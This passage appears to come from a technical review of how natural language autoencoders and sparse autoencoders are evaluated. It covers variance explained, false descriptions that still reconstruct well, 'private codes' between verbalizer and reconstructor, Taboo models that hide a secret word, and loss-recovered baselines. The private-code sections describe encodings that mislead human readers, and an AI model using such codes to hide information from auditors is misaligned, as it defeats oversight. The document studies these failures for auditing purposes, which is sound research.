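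$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - (1 - F)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{V}$$

The table shows what this does to an NLA with $F = 0.60$.

| $V/\sigma^2$ | $F$ for the fine-tuned model's own mean | Standard FVE of the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.33 |

The Taboo prompts are all rewordings of the same request, so activations on them may well vary less than on the neutral prompts. If so, the NLAs' standard FVE on Taboo prompts would be lower than $F$, and possibly below 0. The same applies to the original model's scores on Taboo prompts, because the variance of its activations there also differs from $\sigma^2$.

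The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the error from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $0.4\sigma^2$ and the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $0.7\sigma^2$. Then $F$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while standard FVE falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The gains for Qwen and Gemma therefore show that the reconstructions came closer to the activations, but not that the NLA became better at telling the activations apart.

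The fixed denominator still suits Blasi Núñez and colleagues' question of whether an NLA's error grows when the model changes. But the absolute level of $F$ shouldn't be compared with the 0.752 on the Qwen model card, because ten short sentences about everyday scenes probably vary much less than a mix of chats and web pages.

### Descriptions of the fine-tuned models

Reconstruction error does not measure whether the verbalizer's text contains information about the fine-tuning. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the four released verbalizers unchanged on twelve Taboo models whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions for 14 to 27% of token positions.

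A verbalizer could produce a word by inferring it from the surrounding text. To rule this out, Torrielli and colleagues looked at positions where the text was identical for the three copies of each target model and contained none of the words. The verbalizers produced the correct word at 12 to 25% of these positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizers must therefore have used information that fine-tuning had added to the activations.

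Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbalizers the difference between the fine-tuned and the original activation and checked whether the description named the secret word. FVE doesn't seem to predict success on this test well. Gemma-3-12B did worst of the four models although its FVE had barely changed, while Llama did better even though its FVE had fallen the most. The evidence is indirect because FVE was measured on whole activations. A difference lacks the large component that all of a model's activations share, so it is unlike anything in the NLA's training data.

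### One NLA on 28 layers

An NLA that also worked on neighbouring layers would remove the need to train one for each layer. In *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, Kameshr describes a small NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a single GPU for about $25. Its warm start used descriptions written by the released Qwen verbalizer. Kameshr then ran the new NLA on all 28 layers of the model, numbered 0 to 27, using 2,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, medical abstracts, code and Reddit.

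The experiment compared the reconstructions with two baselines. For the random baseline, the verbalizer describes a vector of random noise, and the reconstructor's output from that description is scored against a real activation. The description contains no information about the activation, so any similarity comes from what the reconstructor produces regardless of the description. Even a method that learned only the typical direction of a layer's activations could beat this baseline.

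The shuffled baseline uses descriptions of real activations but pairs them with the wrong texts. The reconstruction from text A is scored against the activation from text B at the same layer. Knowing the layer's typical direction gives no advantage here, because the real and shuffled reconstructions have the same average. To see what the comparison measures, let $x$ be an activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{\hat{x}}$. If the pairs are shuffled at random,

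$$\text{shuffled error} - \text{real error} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[x\cdot\hat{x}] - \bar{x}\cdot\bar{\hat{x}}\right)$$

The right-hand side is twice the total covariance between activations and reconstructions. It is positive when the two tend to vary together across texts, even if every reconstruction is off by the same large vector.

The shifted version of the four-vector example has this pattern. Its reconstructions have an FVE of −0.90 because they all share an offset, but the average FVE over all sixteen pairings of an activation with a reconstruction is −2.30. The reconstructions are worse than predicting the mean but much better than mismatched ones, so they contain information about the individual activations. A perfect method would score 1 on the real pairs and about −1 on shuffled ones, since the squared distance between two unrelated activations is on average twice the variance.

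All 28 layers beat the random baseline in Kameshr's test, but layers 0, 1 and 27 did not reliably beat the shuffled baseline. At those layers, the descriptions carried no detectable information about the particular text. With 2,000 texts, even a small advantage can be statistically significant, so beating the shuffled baseline at the other 25 layers doesn't by itself show that the NLA is useful there.

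Layers 10 to 25 did well on every measure, with positive FVE, average cosine similarity above 0.50 and Recall@10 above 0.40. Recall@10 measures how often the right activation is among the ten best matches for a reconstruction, out of 500 activations from the same layer. Random guessing would score 0.02. If the 500 came equally from the five sources, a description that identified only the source would narrow the choice to about 100 activations and score about 0.10. A score of 0.40 therefore requires more than recognising code or medical text. But Recall@10 depends only on which activations are closest to the reconstruction, so a reconstruction can be far from its target and still count as a success.

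### Whether the layer scores fit together

A cosine just above 0.50 is hard to reconcile with a positive FVE. By the earlier formula for unit-length vectors, FVE is positive only if the average cosine exceeds $(1 + \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2)/2$, so a value just above 0.50 would be enough only if the mean activation were close to zero.

The cosines at most of these layers may have been well above 0.50. If not, the FVE must have been calculated differently, for example by letting the reconstructions be shorter than the activations. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.50 has a squared error of 1 at length 1, and 0.75 at the length that minimizes the error. Even the lower error would give a positive FVE only if the squared length of the mean activation were below 0.25.

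The positive scores at distant layers call for caution for another reason. The reconstructor learned to produce layer-20 activations and receives only text, so it can't adjust for a description that came from layer 10. Its outputs should stay near the layer-20 average, and the difference between the two layers' averages would then count as error. This offset affects retrieval and the shuffled baseline less, so they are better evidence than FVE that the descriptions transfer.

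Kameshr also rescaled the activations from each layer to the typical length at layer 20 and found no effect. Kameshr concludes in the card that the verbalizer responds to the direction of an activation and not its length. Rescaling would also have no effect if the program already sets every input to a fixed length, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do.

Transfer may also be narrower for other models and prompts. On mathematics problems, the released NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B worked to some extent on a few layers near the one they were trained on, but not across half of the network.

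### Pretraining text and chat

Token type may affect reconstruction as much as subject matter does. One informal experiment ran the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B on 20,000 random tokens from a pretraining collection and 20,000 from chats. About 80% of the descriptions for chat tokens began with the word "Structured", compared with 7% for pretraining tokens. But both kinds of text were familiar to the NLA, since half of its reinforcement learning data came from chats, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar text.

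In the chat sample, the NLA reconstructed activations well on whole words and less well on spaces and punctuation. This is probably because a word gives a lot of information about what the model is processing, while a space or comma can occur in almost any context. Deleting the last paragraph of a description, which usually discusses the current token, hurt reconstruction much more than deleting the two paragraphs before it.

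An average over tokens therefore depends on the mix of token types. Code and tables contain more spaces and punctuation than novels do, so an NLA could have a larger error on them even if its error on each type of token were the same in both. The choice of token positions also affects the mix. In the tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, one activation in four came from the end of the prompt, which was nearly always a full stop or a question mark. This affects the original and fine-tuned models equally, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them, but it could lower the absolute scores.

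### A negative score on the original model

An NLA can also score below 0 on the model and layer it was trained for. In a test on about 900 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The released NLAs reconstructed the activation at the last token before the answer. The baseline was the average direction of these activations, rescaled to length 1. This baseline is slightly easier to beat than the true mean.

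The Qwen NLA had a larger error than this constant, although it had scored 0.752 on its training data. The NLAs for Gemma and Llama had smaller errors than the constant. The Qwen NLA's reconstructions still depended on the problem, since each matched the activations for its own problem better than those for other problems.

Much of the Qwen NLA's error came from a shared offset. On the 123 easiest problems, adding one constant vector to every reconstruction, so that their average matched the average activation, put more than three quarters of them ahead of the baseline. Estimating the vector on half of the problems and applying it to the rest made little difference, so the correction wasn't just fitting noise. The negative score therefore reflected both a systematic error, which the vector could mostly correct, and a modest ability to tell the problems apart.

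A harder version of the test used a single problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys and varied only the price. All three NLAs did worse than the average direction. The Gemma NLA still responded to the price, but the Qwen NLA showed no sign of doing so.

The error can exceed the variance simply because the activations are so alike, as with the standard-form contracts in the earlier example. If an NLA has an FVE of 0.75 on varied text and its error stays the same, this happens once the variance falls below a quarter of its value on varied text.

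## Explanations that reconstruct well but are false

An NLA can reconstruct activations well even if nearly everything in its descriptions is false. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' released code, using 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000. The two differed only in their warm start, when the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn from descriptions Claude wrote. Claude described each passage as usual for the control, but for the other NLA it had to write something false that was related to the passage's main features.

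One passage advertised an Amsterdam workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages, that the text had already listed four compulsory materials, and that the last word, "wheat", ended a digression on Japanese pottery. The passage did end in "wheat", but Claude invented the rest. Claude almost always quoted the final words correctly, even though it was told to make every statement false.

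The researchers then trained both NLAs on reconstruction as usual. To measure plausibility, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1 against its passage, with generous partial credit.

| | Control | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
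| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

(The FVE figures after the warm start seem to be for the reconstructor reading Claude's own descriptions, since the control's 0.61 is well above the usual figure when the verbalizer writes them.)

Training on reconstruction removed nearly all the difference in FVE between the two NLAs, but the second NLA's descriptions stayed almost entirely false. The control's descriptions also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. The final FVE scores alone gave little reason to prefer either NLA, although the control's share of plausible claims was about eleven times the second NLA's.

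The outputs looked similar too. For a blog post about gym training that broke off partway through "exercise", both NLAs identified the general subject and the final fragment, "exer". But the control described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly and disabled people, and the other NLA described a book about designing exercise programmes.

### What the claims were checked against

Opus compared the claims with the passage, not with what Qwen was computing. If Qwen's activation encoded a mistake about the passage, an accurate description of the activation would be false of the text, which is why the researchers wrote "plausible" instead of "true". Such mistakes can't explain the main result, though. The two NLAs described the same activations and reconstructed them almost equally well, but where their descriptions contradict each other, at least one must be wrong whatever Qwen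 was computing.

The small size of both Qwen2.5-7B and the training set is a more serious limitation. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on plausibility. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, as were 28% of its claims about particular entities and 24% of its claims about details. Its FVE was only 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's, so ranking the three NLAs by FVE would put the most plausible one last. The comparison is loose, because the two projects sorted and judged claims differently and the FVEs come from different models.

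Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the false claims of their NLAs usually fit the theme of the text. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king from that dynasty whom the passage never mentions. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods.

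They also found that descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested, for instance about a user's gender or occupation. This can happen even as plausibility falls from 21% to 7.6%. If the verbalizer starts to guess at specifics, its descriptions can reveal more about a user while a smaller share of their claims is true. For example, "a text about exercise" is less likely to be wrong than "marketing for rehabilitation equipment". The difference between the models may also help explain the results.

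### How much the last few words contribute

The false descriptions usually got the end of the passage right, and that part seems to matter most for reconstruction. In the informal experiment on the Gemma-3-12B NLA, deleting the last paragraph of a description worsened reconstruction far more than deleting the two before it. Those two paragraphs cover the kind of document and the nearby text, a format that probably comes from the warm-start instructions.

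The earlier paragraphs still had some effect. Replacing a paragraph with one from an unrelated description hurt reconstruction more than deleting it did, so text on other subjects does affect the reconstructor's output.

Another run in the Qwen experiment used only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions for the warm start. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 training steps, compared with 0.70 for the control after about 780. A different run replaced the descriptions with the last 64 tokens of the passage. The verbalizer was bad at copying these tokens. The NLA's FVE started at 0.19 but also ended at 0.67. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, the NLA produced an old-fashioned speech about friendship that repeated the passage's closing words, "it will be better for". The experiment was quick, and the person who ran it had little confidence in the details.

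In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description of the activation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, which is within the usual range for NLAs on other models. This isn't very surprising, because the activation belongs to the last token and the model uses it to predict what follows.

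The last few tokens would therefore be a harder baseline to beat than the mean activation. Bazzani and Mossing compared their 0.64 with an FVE of about 0.8 for an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. Quotation may also explain some of the remaining difference, since this NLA's descriptions shared runs averaging 11.2 tokens with the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. They point out that such quotations could convey much of an activation to the reconstructor without describing it usefully for a reader, though they saw little sign that this harmed their other test scores.

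### Why false claims cost so little

The squared error of an NLA's reconstruction can fall without the description becoming any truer. The training reward is the negative of this error, so FVE is in effect the training target as well as the score. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement of the method, also defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

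The best reconstruction from a description $z$ is the average of all the activations that the verbalizer describes that way, $\mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$. Suppose the verbalizer adds a claim $u$ and the reconstructor learns the best output for the longer description. The expected squared error then falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z, u] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\rVert^2$$

This quantity doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. It is never negative, is zero if the claim adds no information about the activation, and is large if the claim separates activations that lie far apart.

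The earlier example of a verbalizer confusing Paris and Rome shows how small the incentive for accuracy can be. Suppose texts about the two cities are equally common, and their activations differ along one direction, with value 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The variance along this direction is then 1, and suppose the total variance is 100. If the verbalizer names the right city with probability $p$, the best reconstructor outputs $2p-1$ along this direction when it reads "Paris" and $1-2p$ when it reads "Rome". Naming a city then raises FVE by $(2p-1)^2/100$.

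| How often the verbalizer names the right city | Gain in FVE |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.0100 |
| 75% of the time | 0.0025 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 25% of the time | 0.0025 |
| Never | 0.0100 |

A verbalizer that is always wrong achieves the same fraction of variance explained as one that is always right, and one that guesses at random scores only 0.01 lower. By contrast, if the final word accounts for 60 of the 100 units of variance, naming it correctly adds 0.60 to the score.

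The one drawback of useless claims is that they take up space. The Qwen NLAs could write at most 150 tokens per description, and two further runs showed the effect of this limit. In one, the researchers ended each of Claude's descriptions with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the verbalizer's output within 100 training steps. In the other, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city.

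Most of the false claims in the main experiment survived, probably because they varied with the passage. An invented origin for a textile craft still indicates that the text is about textile crafts, and a reconstructor trained on many such inventions can learn which passages they go with. The researchers suggest that this and the correct final words could both help explain the high FVE.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a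 false claim about the model's purpose would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. Claims about purpose matter most to someone checking a model for hidden aims, who can't verify them by rereading the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have evidence that some claims about plans are right. At the end of the first line of a couplet, an NLA's description indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the scaled difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but object that an edit can move the activation to another region without proving that the activation plays the role described. For the rhyme, the objection seems weak, because the model's output changed much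 as the edited plan would predict. But this evidence came from intervening in the model, and a high FVE wouldn't have provided it.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on individual claims, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit scores reconstructions by cosine similarity after subtracting the mean activation, and then adjusts for chance:

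$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

Here $c_0$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and the activations of other passages. A score of 0 means chance level and 1 means a perfect match. For this NLA $c_0$ was −0.001, so the adjustment made almost no difference.

The NLA's reconstructions had a centred cosine of 0.84 on ordinary web text. If they have the best possible lengths, this corresponds to an FVE of roughly 0.84² = 0.71, which is close to the 0.752 on the NLA's model card.

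Dingeto tests a claim by having a language model replace it with a false alternative and leave the rest of the description unchanged. The claim is called grounded if giving the reconstructor the edited description lowers the score by more than a set threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05, and 1.6% at 0.10.

This method only works if the edits are small. One language model that Dingeto tried often also rewrote the surrounding text, and the extra changes inflated the share of grounded claims roughly sevenfold. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

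The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test has low sensitivity. In a control, it detected topics known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If it detects specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7 or 8%. The share would be higher if specific claims are harder to detect than topics. Even so, the reconstruction would probably not depend on most of the claims.

Part of the problem is that the activation may not contain the details. When Dingeto trained linear classifiers to read specific facts from single activations, their accuracy was about 6% after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general meaning of the text. A verbalizer that includes specifics anyway will often have to guess. Those guesses contain little information about the activation, so the reconstructor has little use for them.

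Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to see which parts the score depends on.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

Hiding the description's content words removed nearly all of the score, while rewording them removed relatively little. The score therefore depends on the general meaning of the description and can stay high when any one detail is wrong.

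Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether reconstruction could pick out the correct description of an activation from a pair. A released reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B generated an activation from each description, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the original activation was selected. The correct description was selected in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the correct one was selected 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50%, and with only 35 conversations the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%.

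The geometry explains why a single claim matters so little. The reconstructions missed the activations by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moved a reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is a good approximation for these angles, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

The increase of 0.06 degrees is the average Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. It raises the squared error by about half a percent, which would lower an FVE of 0.75 by roughly 0.001. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

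Denamganaï's figure of 60.2% may be too pessimistic, because the test treats the original description as true. The false warm-start experiment suggests that most claims by NLAs for this model are false even after a normal warm start. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and we would expect about 50% on those.

Šekrst and Geld report that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also removed single claims about the text from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones, but both trends were noisy. The share of false claims stayed flat during training, which suggests that the advantage of true claims was too weak to guide it.

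### Private codes

Reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they can learn to use a false phrase as a label for something else, like the swapped names of Paris and Rome. Dingeto calls this a private code. Private codes are hard to identify in ordinary text because nobody knows exactly what an activation contains, so Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from templates.

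In one template, a person's name, a place and an object come before the point where the NLA reads the activation. An activity and an ending come after it, so the activation can't contain them. One story had Mia in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, then painted and found a shell. The description scored 0.94.

Replacing the false word "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, and replacing the false word "mirror" with another object lowered it by 0.11. Replacing "paint", an activity that was still in the future, lowered it by 0.14. Replacing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01. The false words evidently conveyed something to the reconstructor, but they would have misled a person reading them. Such private codes appeared in all five standard training runs. For the affected parts of the story, the share of claims the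 reconstruction depended on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of claims that were true.

An independent reconstructor can expose such codes. Dingeto trained one on none of the pair's descriptions and repeated the test. For the coded parts of the stories, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims that had affected the original reconstruction still affected the new one, whereas we would expect a reconstructor that was simply worse to depend less on them too. The overall score also fell by 0.17 to 0.38, which roughly indicates how much of the original score came from the pair's own conventions.

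There is less sign of private codes in the released Qwen NLA. Denamganaï used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rewrite descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for another conversation, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2%. About one rewrite in 20 moved it more than a quarter of the way, for no reason visible in the text.

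Rewriting the descriptions can't rule out every private code. A paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still puts her at a market, so a code that uses false content would survive. Detecting such a code requires a reconstructor that hasn't learned it. One test would be to give the descriptions from the false warm start to the control's reconstructor. If FVE stayed near 0.68, the score must come from things both NLAs express in the same way, such as the final words. A large fall would suggest that the NLA with the false warm start relied on its own conventions.

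### Longer training and rewards for truth

More training on reconstruction can make descriptions less useful even as FVE rises. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 training steps, averaging over twelve NLAs for Qwen3-8B. One test took the model's activation just before it answered a maths problem and checked whether the description mentioned a plausible way to solve the problem. Others checked whether descriptions revealed when a book was written, or the secret word of a "Taboo" model.

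Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for maths and historical period fell while reconstruction kept improving. The scores for secret words and for concepts injected into the activations kept rising for most of training. The scores for a blogger's age and for the influence of a misleading hint stayed about the same.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops some useful information in favour of details that help reconstruction more. This is plausible, since these descriptions were also limited to 150 tokens. A remark about the century of a book might help an auditor but account for little of the variance, and the verbalizer could use the same space for another guess at the next words. They didn't test this directly. The scores may instead be flat because the activations contain little information about a blogger's age or about what the model would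 have done without the hint.

An obvious remedy is to reward truth as well. After the 500 steps, Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs for 50 more steps and also rewarded them for accuracy, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. Opus read the text up to the chosen token and four possible continuations, then rated the accuracy of each description from 1 to 9. They scaled this reward to account for about half of the variation in the total reward. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and most other scores did not fall much.

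The exception was that the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts injected into the activations. This may be a side effect of checking claims against the passage. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the passage, so a verbalizer that has learned to stay close to the passage will tend to leave it out.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of them, mainly because they became vague. For a notice about an event at Cornell's Korean language programme, an ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

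Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, using two training methods. The reward went up with both methods, but in the separate audit 2.5% and 2.0% of claims were grounded, compared with 2.1% before training. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed how the reward counted them.

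## Reconstructions that score well but damage the model

Researchers can also test reconstructions by running the model on a text and replacing each activation at a chosen layer with its reconstruction. The later layers then compute their predictions from the reconstructions. If the reconstructions keep what those layers use, the model should predict about as well as it does with the original activations.

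The usual measure of damage is the model's loss, the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises from 3.0 with the original activations to 3.3 with the reconstructions, the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a quarter, since $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$.

### Why equal errors can do unequal harm

Let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the change that the swap makes to an activation. If the change is small, the loss $L$ changes by roughly

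$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the loss at $x$ in each direction, and $H$ describes how that slope changes nearby. The squared error, $\delta\cdot\delta$, counts a change of a given length the same in every direction, but the loss can change a lot along one direction and hardly at all along another.

Suppose activations vary along two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. Each unit of squared error raises the loss by 0.01 along the first direction and by 0.5 along the second. One method reconstructs the first direction perfectly and ignores the second. Another has an average squared error of 1 along the first direction and none along the second. Both methods have an FVE of 0.99, but the first method raises the loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.01. An SAE with few active features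 will tend to make the more harmful error, because leaving out a low-variance direction adds little squared error.

Whether SAE errors seem unusually harmful depends on what they are compared with. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the effect disappeared in two follow-up studies, which changed activations along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. A random direction probably has little to do with anything the later layers use, so SAE errors look more harmful by comparison.

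### Loss recovered and its baselines

A rise of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing how much damage was possible. Researchers therefore often report loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction with a crude replacement, or ablation, of the activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as the ablation does. Karvonen and colleagues ablate by setting the activation to zero, but setting it to its mean is also common. Suppose zero ablation raises the loss to 12 and mean ablation raises it to 7.

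| What the later layers receive | Loss | Recovered against zero | Recovered against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Reconstruction | 3.3 | 96.7% | 92.5% |
| Mean activation | 7.0 | 55.6% | 0% |
| Zero vector | 12.0 | 0% | −125% |

When the baseline is zero, a method that ignores its input and always returns the mean recovers more than half of the loss. The zero baseline is also very weak in this example. Its loss of 12 is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens.

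In the comments on *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, Leo Gao of OpenAI asked why they had measured loss recovered against a baseline of zeroed activations, which in his experiments destroyed the model's predictions completely. He doubted that recovering 90% meant much on this scale, because GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss. For example, if the losses were 3 for GPT-2, 2 for GPT-4 and 12 for the ablated model, GPT-2 would score (12 − 3)/(12 − 2) = 90%.

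Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, called the zero baseline "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred the mean. He added that the choice didn't affect their comparison of Gated and ordinary SAEs. He is right for SAEs on the same layer, because changing the baseline rescales their scores without changing their order. Arthur Conmy, another author, said they used zero mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. It was also easier to explain, because a mean baseline requires stating which data the mean comes from. They put the raw losses in an updated version so readers could do their own rescaling.

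Gao proposed instead measuring the damage by the compute needed to train a smaller model with the same loss as the damaged one. Conmy objected that this would take a lot of compute and require data on smaller models. Gao replied that many model families already include smaller models, which take little compute to train compared with the large one. Nanda liked the idea but thought it would be hard to estimate the relation between compute and loss precisely enough.

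Comparisons between parts of a model are harder. Conmy noted that inserting an SAE's output usually raises the loss least for attention layers, more for MLPs, and most for the vector that one layer passes to the next. An attention SAE could therefore do little damage just because that component matters little to the loss. Loss recovered adjusts for this, but it can rank reconstructions in the opposite order from the raw losses. If another component's reconstruction raised the loss by only 0.2, from 3.0 to 3.2, and ablating that component raised it to 5, loss recovered would be 90%, lower than the 96.7% in the table.

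*VASAE* (2026) uses the zero vector as its baseline and *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the dataset mean, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Loss recovered can also exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions with a lower loss than the original activations. Its method selects a layer using the next token, which could have leaked the answer, but the loss was still 0.206 lower than with the original activations when the selection used the model's most likely token instead of the true one. Such a reconstruction improves the predictions on this text, but a researcher who wants to explain the original model should also measure how much the predictions changed. One way to measure this is the KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, which is zero only if they are identical.

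### Higher variance explained, higher loss

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares variance explained with the effect on loss. For the main experiment, the author trained 36 SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. The SAEs had $k$ = 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 active features, and each was trained on 10 million tokens. The author tested them on 200 other passages of 256 tokens each.

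The log uses its own loss score, $2 - L_{\text{reconstructed}}/L_{\text{original}}$, which is 1 if the loss stays the same and 0 if it doubles. The reconstruction in the table above would score 0.90. At the middle layer with eight active features, the larger model's SAE had the higher R-squared (the log's name for FVE), 0.96 against 0.81, but its reconstructions raised the loss by 76.5%, compared with 66% for the smaller model. The same pattern appeared at every sparsity level:

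| Larger model compared with smaller | 8 features | 16 features | 32 features | 64 features | 128 features | 256 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in R-squared | +0.154 | +0.112 | +0.084 | +0.057 | +0.036 | +0.017 |
| Difference in loss score | −0.106 | −0.068 | −0.017 | −0.027 | −0.032 | −0.037 |

The author attributes this partly to the larger model's greater activation variance, which raises R-squared, and partly to low-variance directions that affect the loss.

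PC1 probably accounts for much of the rise in R-squared. The log includes the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It is close to 1 when a single direction holds nearly all the variance. The ratio was 1.18 in the larger model and 3.96 in the smaller one, so PC1 held 85 to 92% of the variance in the larger model and 25 to 50% in the smaller one. If both SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, the larger model's SAE left 26 to 50% of the other variance unexplained, and the smaller model's left 26 to 39%. The larger model's SAE may therefore have been no better outside PC1.

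The evidence that reconstructions damage larger models more is weak. There was only one training run per SAE, and the 95% intervals for the loss scores at $k = 8$ overlap widely (0.17 to 0.47 for the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.38 for the larger). In a second experiment that added Pythia-160M, the loss score fell steadily as model size increased at 8 and 16 features, but not at 32 or 64.

The loss score also divides by each model's own loss, and the author warns that this can affect comparisons between models. At $k = 8$, the smaller model's loss rose by more in absolute terms if its original loss was more than 16% above the larger model's. At $k = 32$, the same is true if its original loss was more than about 6% higher.

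Many of the SAEs' directions were never active on the test text, especially in the larger model, which suggests that 10 million training tokens were too few. The author retrained three of the SAEs for longer.

| Model | Active features | Training tokens | Rise in loss | Directions ever active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 10 million | 66% | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 50 million | 33% | 44% |
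| Pythia-70M | 32 | 10 million | 27% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 100 million | 10% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 10 million | 29% | 50% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 100 million | 8% | 94% |

With 32 features and more training, the larger model was damaged less than the smaller one. The author did not retrain the larger model's SAE with eight features, where the original gap was widest, so we don't know whether that gap would remain. The longer run on the smaller model halved the rise in loss while raising R-squared only from 0.81 to 0.86, so a modest gain in R-squared can come with a large improvement in the model's predictions.

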